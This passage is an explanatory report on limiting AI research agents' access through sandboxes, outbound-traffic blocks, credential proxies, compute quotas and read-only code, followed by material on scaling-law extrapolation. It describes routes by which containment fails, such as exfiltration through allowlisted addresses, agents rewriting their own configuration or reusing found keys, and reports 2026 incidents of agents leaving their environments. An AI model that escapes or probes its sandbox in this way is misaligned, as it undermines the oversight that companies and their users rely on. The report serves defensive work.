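# Sandboxed clusters and narrow tasks: limiting what AI research agents can reach

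## What do AI research agents do, and what access does frontier research usually involve?

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, launch experiments and read the results over many steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both use such agents to help build their next models. The work can involve access to the things a company guards most carefully, including its training code, its models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and its cluster. The cluster is a large set of networked accelerators (AI chips) that researchers share through a scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run. A company can withhold some of this access by technical means, which makes an agent safer to run but may also make it a worse researcher.

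AI research agents vary in how much they do on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a company report on agents in its own laboratory, describes the current level as an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and experiment with less supervision. Such a system would probably need to read much more than the automated intern, which can be given whatever its task requires, because it would have to find out which questions are worth asking.

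### One experiment, from question to result

Suppose a team suspects that stricter filtering of the training data would make a model better at mathematics. Before anyone writes code, a person or an agent checks whether colleagues have already tried this and what happened. The agent then edits the training code so that the new run differs from the old one only in the filter. It submits a job to the scheduler, requesting a certain number of accelerators for a certain number of hours. The job loads the data, and perhaps the weights of an existing model, and writes a log that includes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text.

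Many things can go wrong during the run, most of them routine. A machine may drop out, memory may run short, or the loss may rise sharply for no obvious reason. The agent watches the log, looks for the cause of a failure and restarts the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. When the run ends, the agent compares the models with and without the filter. A small gain may be luck, so it may repeat both runs from different random starting values. The next step is to drop the idea, try a variant, or test it on a bigger model.

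OpenAI describes research as a process whose goal is to get an improvement into one of its core models. Along the way, researchers write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, and look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. A good result on a small model doesn't improve anything customers use until it is built into a core model, so an agent could do every step of the small experiment well without ever touching the core model.

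### The six phases and the access they use

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, divides this work more finely in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy, whose own entries are far too broad for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is roughly to solve problems that involve computers. Epoch AI calls its list a first attempt, based on the literature and brainstorming, but OpenAI has already used the six phases to classify what its coding agents do. The phases don't specify what access is required, but this follows fairly directly from the work.

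| Phase | What it covers | Access it normally uses |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Internal documents, past results, compute budgets |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Internal documents, earlier results, source code (to read) |
| Build | Code and datasets | Source code (to read and change), training data, a little compute for tests |
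| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Scheduler, accelerators, model weights, data, live logs |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work | Logs, evaluation results, often model weights |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Internal documents and messages (to read and write) |

Deciding which experiments to run takes almost no computing but requires wide reading about things like what failed last year, what another team is about to finish, and how much compute is free, while running an experiment can take a lot of hardware and very little reading. The stakes also vary a lot within the "run" phase. An agent that monitors one training run needs to read its log and restart it. An agent that keeps a large cluster healthy works on machines that everybody's jobs depend on, and an agent that looks after production serving works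 on systems that customers are using at that moment.

According to OpenAI, research and infrastructure code was the dominant category of agent output in January 2026. By August every category had grown, with notable rises in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Token counts are a poor guide to value because a one-sentence decision to abandon a project may save a month of work.

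Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two cases that show how much access can differ between useful jobs. In the first, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This work seems to require little beyond the code, a machine to run it on and a clock.

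In the other case, a routine upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one environment setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. An agent without cluster access could have suggested causes, but somebody else would have had to test them.

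### Why a company might withhold access

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain capability and access. The most damage an agent could do with its access, whatever its intentions, is usually called the blast radius.

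An agent can do harm without any bad intentions of its own. Anthropic lists among the risks careless or malicious users, models that take a harmful step nobody asked for, and outsiders who plant instructions in a file or tool that the agent reads. Limits on access help against all of these. If a password never enters the environment in which the agent runs, the agent cannot leak it from there, whoever or whatever prompted the attempt. In a research laboratory, an agent with broad rights over the cluster might cancel another user's job or overwrite a checkpoint by mistake, and one that can change production code might put a bug into the company's next model.

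A permission is a technically enforced right to read, change, run or contact something, while an instruction is text meant to guide the model's behaviour. The distinction matters because a model may misread, forget or reason its way around an instruction such as "Do not change the shared training code". If the server that stores the code rejects changes from the agent's account, how the agent interprets the instruction matters little. The software that enforces a permission can also have flaws, but it does not depend on the model's good judgement.

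Anthropic makes the same distinction when it writes that prompts, classifiers and training shape what an agent tends to do, not what it can do. The company reports that an automatic check in Claude Code, its coding agent, catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen, so about one in six gets through. Requiring a person to approve each action is also a weak barrier, since users accepted roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

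Under the principle of least privilege, the standard rule for granting permissions, a program or person should hold only the permissions that the current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. They reasoned that fewer privileges mean less damage from an accident and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Anthropic applies the same logic when it observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to a live system.

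Least privilege requires someone to specify in advance what access a job needs. This is easy for a payroll program but harder in research, where the next step depends on the last result. An agent trying to explain a strange loss curve may need a file that nobody thought of when setting its permissions. A tempting solution is to give the agent all the permissions of the researcher who started it. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suspects the answer will be a blend.

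Permissions also combine across agents. If one agent writes task files but cannot run anything, and another runs whatever those files describe, the first can in effect launch jobs, even though each looks harmless when reviewed separately. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient for this reason. He proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, either because one writes something that another reads or because the two can exchange messages. The map includes a link if it spans enough of the organisation, by a threshold that the company's security staff set, and a link means only that influence is possible. The reviewer then counts the actions of every agent that a given agent can influence as part of that agent's reach. This is a formal proposal with an illustrative example, and Parisel offers it as a supplement to ordinary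 access control.

For research agents, least privilege comes down to four main restrictions:

- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an agent's code runs without reaching other systems except through permitted routes.
- A compute cap is an enforced limit on the accelerators, time or total computation that an agent's experiments may use.
- Read-only access to production code, the shared code with which a company trains and serves its main models, lets an agent study that code but not change it.
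- Narrow tasks come from task decomposition, in which somebody divides a research project into smaller tasks, each with stated inputs, outputs and a test of success, so that the agent needs access only for the task at hand.

### Would the research still be worth having?

Some expect agents to keep most of their value under these limits, because most research is routine. Anthropic points out that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what fails, fix it and repeat. An agent can do a lot of that work in isolation, on small models, with a score to aim for. Anthropic's best example is a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor and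 that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude-powered agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Others expect the valuable work to need the access that a cautious company would withhold. They can cite the same project, because its result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Epoch AI has a related worry that benchmark tasks, such as fine-tuning a small model like GPT-2, are very different from juggling five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. The crashing training jobs also fit this view, since Claude found the fault by experimenting on the live system.

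Anthropic holds that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast. If that is right, an agent that can keep working indefinitely on a modest budget should make considerable progress, but a compute cap would restrict the experiments that progress depends on. It is therefore not obvious whether Anthropic's account suggests that an agent with limited compute could do much useful research.

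The evidence for either view comes largely from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. The most telling comparison would run the same agent on the same project twice, once with full access and once with restricted access. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a restricted agent failed because it lacked access or because it lacked skill. When Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

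## How do isolation, compute caps and read-only code work together?

Suppose a research team asks an agent to test a change to an optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of data. The team suspects the new version would bring a model to the same loss in fewer steps. The agent has to read the current optimiser, write the new one, train small models with each and compare the results. It needs code, data and some accelerators for this, but not the weights of the company's main model, control over other teams' jobs or access to the open internet.

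Sandboxes, compute caps and read-only code can give the agent what it needs and withhold the rest only when they are used together. An agent in a sandbox with no compute cap could fill the cluster with pointless jobs. A cap alone wouldn't stop it from deleting a colleague's dataset, because that takes very little compute. The optimiser test is hypothetical, including its quotas and results, but the tools and rules around it are real.

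### Where the model runs and where its code runs

An agent's model only writes text, such as a request to run a test. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the command and returns the output. This controlling program can run commands on its own machine or send them to another.

Inspect is an open-source framework that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built for testing AI models. As AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. In the optimiser test, the model writes a new version of the optimiser and sends a request to run the unit tests. The tests run in the sandbox, one fails, and the error message goes back to the model. The agent can create files, run programs and even crash the sandbox, but it cannot access Inspect's memory or the servers that hold the model's weights, because both are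 outside the sandbox.

The separation also helps the agent keep working when the sandbox fails. Anthropic first ran the whole of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Any failure during startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help find the fault. This matters for the optimiser test too, because research code often crashes. If a run exhausts the sandbox's memory, the model can read the error and try a smaller batch.

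How hard a sandbox is to escape depends partly on how the company builds it. A container gives a program its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code out. A virtual machine has its own kernel. One lightweight type starts in under 125 milliseconds, according to Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code securely, so using a fresh machine for every test adds little delay. Anthropic also warns that virtual machines are not automatically safer, because their security depends heavily on the software that runs them.

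Inspect's documentation, UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, explains that an agent's tools run in the controlling program, and that only the work they explicitly send to the sandbox runs there. A web search tool, for instance, keeps working when the sandbox has no network. The team might want this, so that the agent can look up papers on optimisers from an otherwise sealed environment. But a carelessly written tool would run with all the access of the controlling program, so the team has to count every tool as part of what the agent can reach.

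By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes return only the last 10 megabytes of each output stream from a command and drop anything earlier without raising an error. A training log longer than that would lose its early steps, which may be where the new optimiser went wrong. UK AISI advises writing long output to a file and reading the file instead.

Isolation can also keep a company's own security staff from seeing what happens inside the sandbox. Many companies run software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, and corporate customers asked Anthropic why theirs could not monitor Cowork's virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked the security software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A laboratory could monitor some of the activity by recording each command as the controlling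 program passes it in, though the recording would not show everything the command then does.

### Blocking outbound traffic by default

The agent next tries to install a plotting library and copy another group's published optimiser for comparison. Both downloads fail because the sandbox blocks all outbound traffic except to approved destinations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Blocking only known dangerous destinations would leave gaps, because nobody can list them all. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, also blocks traffic by default for the sandboxes in Hawk, its system for running evaluations. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox can by default reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers in the same task.

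A researcher can then allow access to the sites the task requires. For the optimiser test, she adds the exact names of a package index and a code-hosting site to the allowlist, the list of permitted destinations. In Hawk's strict mode, requests to such sites normally go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to fetch things and refuses most requests to send them. On the large code-hosting sites, an agent can copy a repository but cannot upload changes to one. The optimiser agent can therefore get its library and comparison code, but it cannot publish the company's training code on the code-hosting site.

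An allowlist can still let through more than intended. METR cautions that although the proxy restricts the type of request, the address of a permitted request can carry information out. Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork, which must contact Anthropic's servers to work. Those servers also accepted file uploads to any customer's account, so anything allowed to contact them could send files to a stranger. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token, and it now thinks of each allowlist entry as permitting everything the destination lets a user do.

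A narrower option would be to let the optimiser agent download files from a read-only internal copy of the package index. But many sandboxes would probably use the same copy, and anything that several sandboxes share can connect them. A shared cache, folder or results database could create the kind of link between agents that Parisel's map of influence is meant to detect.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut back on shared services for security reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company reconfigured its research environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services. Anthropic retired some shared services and now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Neither company could remove all of them, because researchers need to see each other's results and jobs need to load common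 data. The practical aim is to let agents read shared resources but write only to their own locations.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

The training data sits on an internal server that requires a credential, such as a password or key. Copying the researcher's key into the sandbox would be the simplest solution, but it would give the agent access to everything the key opens for as long as the key is valid.

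A proxy can supply the credential instead. The agent sends a request without one, and the proxy checks the request against its rules, adds the right credential if a rule allows it, and forwards the request. The agent gets the data without seeing the credential. Hawk works this way for named sites, and it also keeps the keys for the AI model away from the agent. The controlling program makes all calls to the model, using a short-lived access token, which is a string that proves its holder may do certain things.

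The proxy can check what a request would do as well as where it goes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how this works when Claude Code, running on Anthropic's servers, saves code to a repository. The sandbox holds only a limited credential made for that purpose. The proxy verifies this credential, checks that the change is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of development in the repository), and only then attaches the real credential.

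For the optimiser test, suppose the team issues a token that lasts one hour and allows three actions: reading one dataset, submitting jobs under one project and saving code to one branch. The proxy blocks any other request, such as saving to the main branch or reading another team's data. If the token leaks, it stops working within the hour.

Security agencies recommend much the same. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on AI agents in May with five partner agencies, including the UK's and Australia's. CyberScoop reports that the guidance calls for a verified identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and human sign-off for actions that the system's designers deem high-impact.

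Short-lived credentials can cause trouble in long experiments. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, requires two-factor login, so a researcher has to approve the first connection by hand before starting an agent. The agent can then reuse that connection, including to reach other machines. CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices* warns that when a credential expires during a task, the agent sees what looks like a failed login and tends to retry. Repeated failures trigger a two-minute block, and each later block lasts twice as long as the one before. The block applies to the network address, so one agent can lock out everyone who shares that address.

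MIT's rule that the agent should stop, tell the user and wait is sensible, but an agent whose credential expires at midnight would sit idle until morning. For the optimiser test, the controlling program could renew the token from outside the sandbox until the team's approval for the task runs out. Jobs already running could continue after the token expires if the service that launched them holds its own credentials.

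A key left in the code is still a risk under either approach. METR notes that the proxy's rules restrict which addresses a request can reach, but not which account it uses. If the agent found another key in the code, it could send a request with that key to a permitted address, and the proxy might well forward it.

### Submitting jobs and enforcing quotas

The unit tests now pass, and the agent is ready to start training. The sandbox has no accelerators, so training has to run elsewhere on the cluster, where even a well-built sandbox can do little to restrict the agent.

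*Using coding agents on Alps*, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's (CSCS) advice to users of its Alps supercomputer, explains that most sandboxes restrict an agent only on the machine where it runs. When the agent submits a job to the scheduler, the job starts on a different machine, without those restrictions and with full access to the user's account. An agent blocked from reading a folder could therefore submit a job that reads it.

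A job-submission service can close this gap. The agent sends it a request specifying which code to run, on what data, with how many accelerators and for how long. The service checks each item, reserves the budget and puts the job in a fresh sandbox. It then submits the job to the scheduler using its own credentials, so the agent never contacts the scheduler directly.

Suppose the team sets these quotas for the optimiser test:

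- 8 accelerators and 4 hours per job
- 2 jobs at once
- 600 accelerator-hours in total (one accelerator running for one hour is one accelerator-hour)
- $2,000 in total, for accelerators and calls to the AI model together

A single run on a small model takes 8 accelerators for 3 hours, or 24 accelerator-hours. One run with each optimiser would be weak evidence, because the old optimiser might do worse only because of a poorly chosen learning rate, the setting for how large each adjustment is. The agent therefore plans to test each optimiser at four learning rates, with three random starting values for each rate. That makes 24 runs and 576 accelerator-hours, just within the limit. With two jobs at a time, the runs take 36 hours. At $3 per accelerator-hour they cost $1,728, which leaves $272 for the agent's own model calls.

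The table shows how the service might respond to a few requests along the way.

| Request | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model with the new optimiser on 8 accelerators, for up to 4 hours | Accept | Within every quota |
| Start a third run while two are training | Hold in the queue | Two jobs at once |
| Check the result on a larger model, with 64 accelerators for 24 hours | Refuse | 1,536 accelerator-hours, over twice the whole budget |
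| Start from the main model's weights | Refuse | The agent's token covers one dataset and no weights |
| Cancel another team's job to free some accelerators | Refuse | The agent can cancel only its own jobs |

The quotas have to work as a set. An agent limited only to 600 accelerator-hours in total could take 600 accelerators for an hour and hold up everyone else, and one limited only to 8 accelerators per job could submit thousands of jobs. The service should also reserve the full 4 hours for each job when accepting it, since otherwise two jobs could both start on the last of the budget. The company also needs a limit for the whole group of agents, because a hundred agents with this allowance could use 60,000 accelerator-hours.

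A compute cap can also make isolation easier. Accelerators in different servers have to exchange data constantly during training, so a large job cannot run without a network. Many servers hold eight accelerators, and a job that fits in one server can run with that server's network switched off.

Published examples of such services are still modest. *Admin Hardening Options* documents a personal project that checks every job an agent submits to Slurm, a widely used scheduler. Its sample quota allows each agent account 64 processors, 2 accelerators and 10 running jobs. According to its disclaimer, no security professional has formally reviewed the design. CSCS points its users to two early-stage tools that intercept job submissions and apply the sandbox on the second machine too. Such checks protect the cluster only if they cover every route to the scheduler, and neither tool covers jobs sent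 through FirecREST, another way to submit work at CSCS.

Some universities publish rules for agents on clusters that thousands of people share. The University of Southern California (USC) installs the same safety layer for every user of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on its two clusters. According to USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, the agent first reads a file of cluster rules, which is only guidance. Fixed permission settings then deny some actions, such as reading the user's private login keys. Finally, a script inspects each shell or file action before it runs, either allows it, blocks it or asks the user, and records the decision in an audit log.

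If the optimiser agent tried to train on a USC login node, one of the shared machines where people sign in and submit jobs, the script would block it and return a message to request a proper job. The user would see the job script before submission and could check the account and the resources requested. The blocking script also stops destructive commands aimed at another group's shared folder, even where ordinary file permissions would allow them. Before relying on the blocking script, USC ran hundreds of made-up actions through it and tested the agents in more than sixty realistic scenarios.

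MIT CSAIL is stricter about where an agent may run. It bans agents from the machines that accept jobs, and a program on those machines kills any it finds. It recommends running the agent on the researcher's laptop and sending only the finished jobs to the cluster. It also tells users to start the agent inside one project's folder, partly because indexing a large shared file system can slow that system down for other users.

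These rules are suited to preventing careless mistakes by agents, which are what universities mostly worry about. They are weaker against an agent or user that tries to get around them. USC CARC acknowledges that users can install their own copy of Codex, and that a hard boundary would also need network and credential controls. An AI company with more capable agents would want to run the checks on machines the agents cannot access.

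Purdue RCAC, which runs Purdue University's research computers, lists using up an allocation and deleting a directory among the damaging mistakes an agent can make. CSCS bills an agent's jobs to the user's project. A compute cap limits how much an agent can spend, but it doesn't prevent the agent from deleting a directory, which takes almost no computing. A cap also doesn't ensure that the money is spent on useful experiments, since researchers may learn little about a large model from 24 runs on small ones.

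### Reading production code and proposing changes

So far the agent has been working on a copy of the optimiser from the company's production code. The sandbox contains a read-only snapshot of that code, taken at one revision. The agent can search the snapshot, follow how the optimiser connects to the rest of the training program and copy any part it needs to change. The operating system blocks any attempt to edit the snapshot itself.

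A frozen snapshot also improves the experiment. Other engineers will keep changing the production code during the 36 hours of training. If the old optimiser ran on Monday's version and the new one on Tuesday's, the comparison would reflect changes to the code as well as the optimiser.

The agent still needs somewhere to write. CSCS gives a sample set-up with a read-only project folder and a separate writable output folder. Anthropic describes another option, in which the agent appears to edit the files normally but its changes go into a separate layer. A person can then inspect the changes and apply or discard them.

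The writable area should never contain the files that define the agent's own limits. By default, Inspect does not give its standard containers write access to any folder on the host machine. UK AISI explains that with write access to even one folder, a malicious agent could rewrite a configuration file to give later runs more privileges. File restrictions therefore protect the network restrictions, which in turn stop the agent from sending out whatever it can read, so Anthropic considers both necessary. In the optimiser test, the quotas, sandbox settings and allowlist should all be outside the agent's reach.

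Read-only access can still leak secrets. Code folders often contain passwords and keys left in settings files, and Anthropic recommends removing these or copying over only the source files that the task requires. For the optimiser, that might mean copying only the training code. But the agent might then not see a file elsewhere in the codebase that relies on the old optimiser's behaviour.

After 36 hours, the agent reports that the new optimiser reaches the old one's final loss in 9% fewer steps. The agent saves about 60 changed lines to its branch and asks for a review, but it cannot merge the branch into the production code. A reviewer reads the lines, runs the production tests and perhaps repeats two of the comparisons, then merges the change or sends it back. Software can do some of the review, and Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they merge.

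Once the change merges, none of the earlier limits apply to it. The new optimiser will run on thousands of accelerators with all the permissions of the main training job. Suppose it fails to save one of its internal values in the checkpoint. The small runs would not have exposed the fault, because they took three hours each and never had to restart. A large run restarts many times, and each restart would disturb the training without any obvious sign. The bug would reach the company's next model even though the sandbox and quotas worked as intended, so the reviewer has to look for problems that a small test could not have revealed.

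The result can affect production even if nobody merges the code. A team that believes the 9% figure might plan its next large run around it, or drop a rival idea. If the agent wrote the script that calculated the figure, a mistake or shortcut in that script directly affects the decision. It is safer to calculate the result where the agent cannot interfere. METR recommends putting a scoring program or hidden tests in a container with no network access, which the trusted controlling program can reach but the agent cannot. For the optimiser test, a separate program could load the saved models and measure their loss on text the agent has never seen.

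### When one of the layers fails

People set up all of these restrictions, and they make mistakes. Suppose the researcher writes a configuration file to give the optimiser agent's sandbox more memory. When Inspect generates this file, it includes a line that switches off the network. UK AISI warns that a custom file completely replaces the generated one. If the researcher leaves that line out, the sandbox can reach the internet. The researcher may not notice the mistake, because nothing visibly breaks and the agent may well work better than before.

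This mistake need not do much damage if the other layers are in place. The cluster's own outbound block still stops the traffic. If that block also fails, the sandbox holds no lasting credentials to steal, and the quotas still limit how much computing the agent can use. The most valuable thing at risk would be the training code in the snapshot.

AI agents left their intended environments in 2026 at more than one company. Afterwards, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also ran automated checks over records of its recent internal evaluations. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary, but it found various misconfigurations that models had used. None of these compromised a system outside the sandbox.

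Anthropic has since added a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed where it should be. It also added a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier can block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and asks its models to look for weaknesses in the underlying software.

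Prompts should also state the limits, and Anthropic recommends phrasing them as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. If the prompt instead said "You do not have internet access", that would now be false, and the agent would have to work out what to make of it. Stating the limits takes little effort and might help if enforcement fails.

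The best way to find a bad setting is to test for it before the real work starts. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to let the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to get out, under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Hawk does not yet run such a test automatically, so METR tells its users to read the final list of permitted destinations before any sensitive run. For the optimiser test, reading the list would take a few minutes and reveal the missing line.

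Several layers of protection are better than one only if they fail separately. A single proxy that filters traffic, adds credentials and forwards jobs would be convenient, but one flaw in it could defeat all three protections. The risk is greater if the company wrote the proxy itself. Anthropic found that standard isolation software, which attackers have been testing for years, held up across its products, while a proxy it had built failed. OpenAI now designs its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service does not, on its own, give access to the internet or to other internal networks. For the optimiser test, this would mean using separate programs with separate credentials for the data, the code and the jobs, and a block on outbound traffic that does not depend on any of them.

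## How far can small experiments stand in for large ones?

The optimiser agent's 9% saving came from a proxy experiment, which is a small, cheap experiment that researchers run to predict the result of a larger one. How well the figure predicts the saving on the company's next model depends on transfer, the extent to which a result from a small or isolated setting holds at full scale or in production.

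Researchers would use small experiments as proxies even if nobody capped their compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the cost of developing a model comes from experiments, not the final training run. Smaller models save a lot of compute, because compute grows with the square of model size when the training data grows in proportion. One run with a billion parameters (individual weights) uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

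A researcher with full access can test many ideas on small models, a few of them on medium-sized ones and perhaps one near full scale. A capped agent has to stop after the small models, so it matters a great deal how much can be learned from those tests.

### How a scaling law extrapolates

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the compute that went into it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual form for compute:

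L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

Here C is the compute and L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however large the run, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other term is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of the exponent as low as 0.05. At that value, doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by only 3.4%, and halving the reducible loss takes about a million times as much compute.

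To use the formula, a team trains models of several sizes and records the final loss of each. It then finds the values of L∞, A and α that fit best, checks the curve against a larger run left out of the fit, and uses the curve to predict the loss at the target size. Omitting the floor, L∞, can make the prediction inaccurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a test on public models in which a law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low at 12 billion parameters (a nat is the usual unit of loss).

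Small experiments can predict the results of large ones very well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies using a thousandth of the compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict results for models 2 to 20 times larger. The paper calls this a clean transfer, but the typical error was roughly 8%, which is too large for choosing between two options that differ by 3%.

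The best-known failure involved the first influential scaling law for language models, from 2020. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), it implied that developers with more compute should enlarge the model much faster than the dataset. A later group repeated the analysis with larger models and a more careful set-up, and found that the two should grow at the same rate. It then trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the two recipes are about equally efficient at the scales the first group tested, but their efficiency differs at larger scales. The mistake was therefore hard to detect in small experiments, and Lourie and colleagues note that it led developers to undertrain several large early models.

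### The size of the gap

Suppose the company gives the optimiser agent a much bigger allowance for a single run: 64 accelerators for one week, each doing an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the run can use

64 × (4 × 10^14) × 604,800 ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 operations.

This is 10,752 accelerator-hours, about 18 times the agent's whole budget in the original test. If the company's next large training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, it will still be roughly 32,000 times bigger than the largest run the agent can try. The agent's 64 accelerators would need about 620 years to complete it.

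Published tests of whether small-scale results hold at larger scales usually span much smaller gaps. *Predict before you train* (2026) predicted the loss of particle-physics models to within 1% at up to 113 times the largest compute used in the fit. Even the thousandfold prediction for the 67-billion-parameter model would have to extend by another factor of 32 to cover the agent's case.

### How a lead can turn into a deficit

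A long extrapolation can rank two options in the wrong order even when each curve is simple. Let x be a run's compute divided by the cap, so x = 1 for the agent's largest run and x = 32,000 for the company's training run. Suppose the baseline's reducible loss is x^−0.050 and a variant's is 0.97 × x^−0.046. The variant has the lower loss at x = 1, but its loss falls slightly more slowly as compute increases.

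| Compute (x) | Baseline | Variant | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.259 | 1.199 | Variant 4.8% better |
| 1 (the cap) | 1.000 | 0.970 | Variant 3% better |
| 2,000 | 0.684 | 0.684 | Level |
| 32,000 | 0.595 | 0.602 | Variant about 1% worse |

These small percentages matter because the curves are so flat. Qiu and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute. In this example, the baseline would need about 1.8 times the compute to match the variant at the cap. At full scale, the variant does only as well as the baseline would with 80% of the compute, so a team that adopted it would waste about a fifth of the compute in its most expensive run.

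The agent could find this out without exceeding its cap by also comparing the two options at x = 0.01. It would see the variant's lead shrink from 4.8% to 3% as compute grows a hundredfold. Both curves are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so the lead should shrink by about the same amount with each further hundredfold increase and disappear near x = 2,000. Small runs of different sizes can therefore recover part of an answer that a single run at the cap would get wrong.

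This works only if the measurements are precise. If each measured lead could be off by half a percentage point, the forecast at x = 32,000 could be off by about two points, which is more than the 1% deficit. With an error of a tenth of a point, the forecast would be off by only 0.4 points, and the reversal would be fairly clear. But random error shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so reducing it fivefold takes about 25 times as many runs. Repeats at x = 0.01 need little compute, but each one at x = 1 needs as much as the largest run the agent can do.

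The example also assumes that the team knows the floor. In practice, the team has to estimate it from the same runs, and this estimate is often the weakest part of the fit. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to different samples of 128 small runs each. The laws agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of the floor varied. *ArchSpace* (2026) tested scaling laws on runs longer than those in the fit, and the predictions were off by about 0.6% for one model family and 1% for another. These errors are about as large as the deficit in the example, although an error that affects both options equally would cancel out.

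Read access to the large run might help more than extra small runs. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a live forecast for a public model with about 535 billion parameters. The project's official scaling law, which used four smaller runs, had an average error of 0.0576 over the next 14 checkpoints. A forecast that also used measurements from the first 3.84% of the large run had an error of 0.0216. The two forecasts also used different methods, so the early measurements may not explain the whole difference. A company could let an agent read the large run's log without letting it start, stop or change anything. This would help the agent predict a run already under way, but not compare it with an option that nobody has tried at that size.

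### Poor tuning can look like an effect of scale

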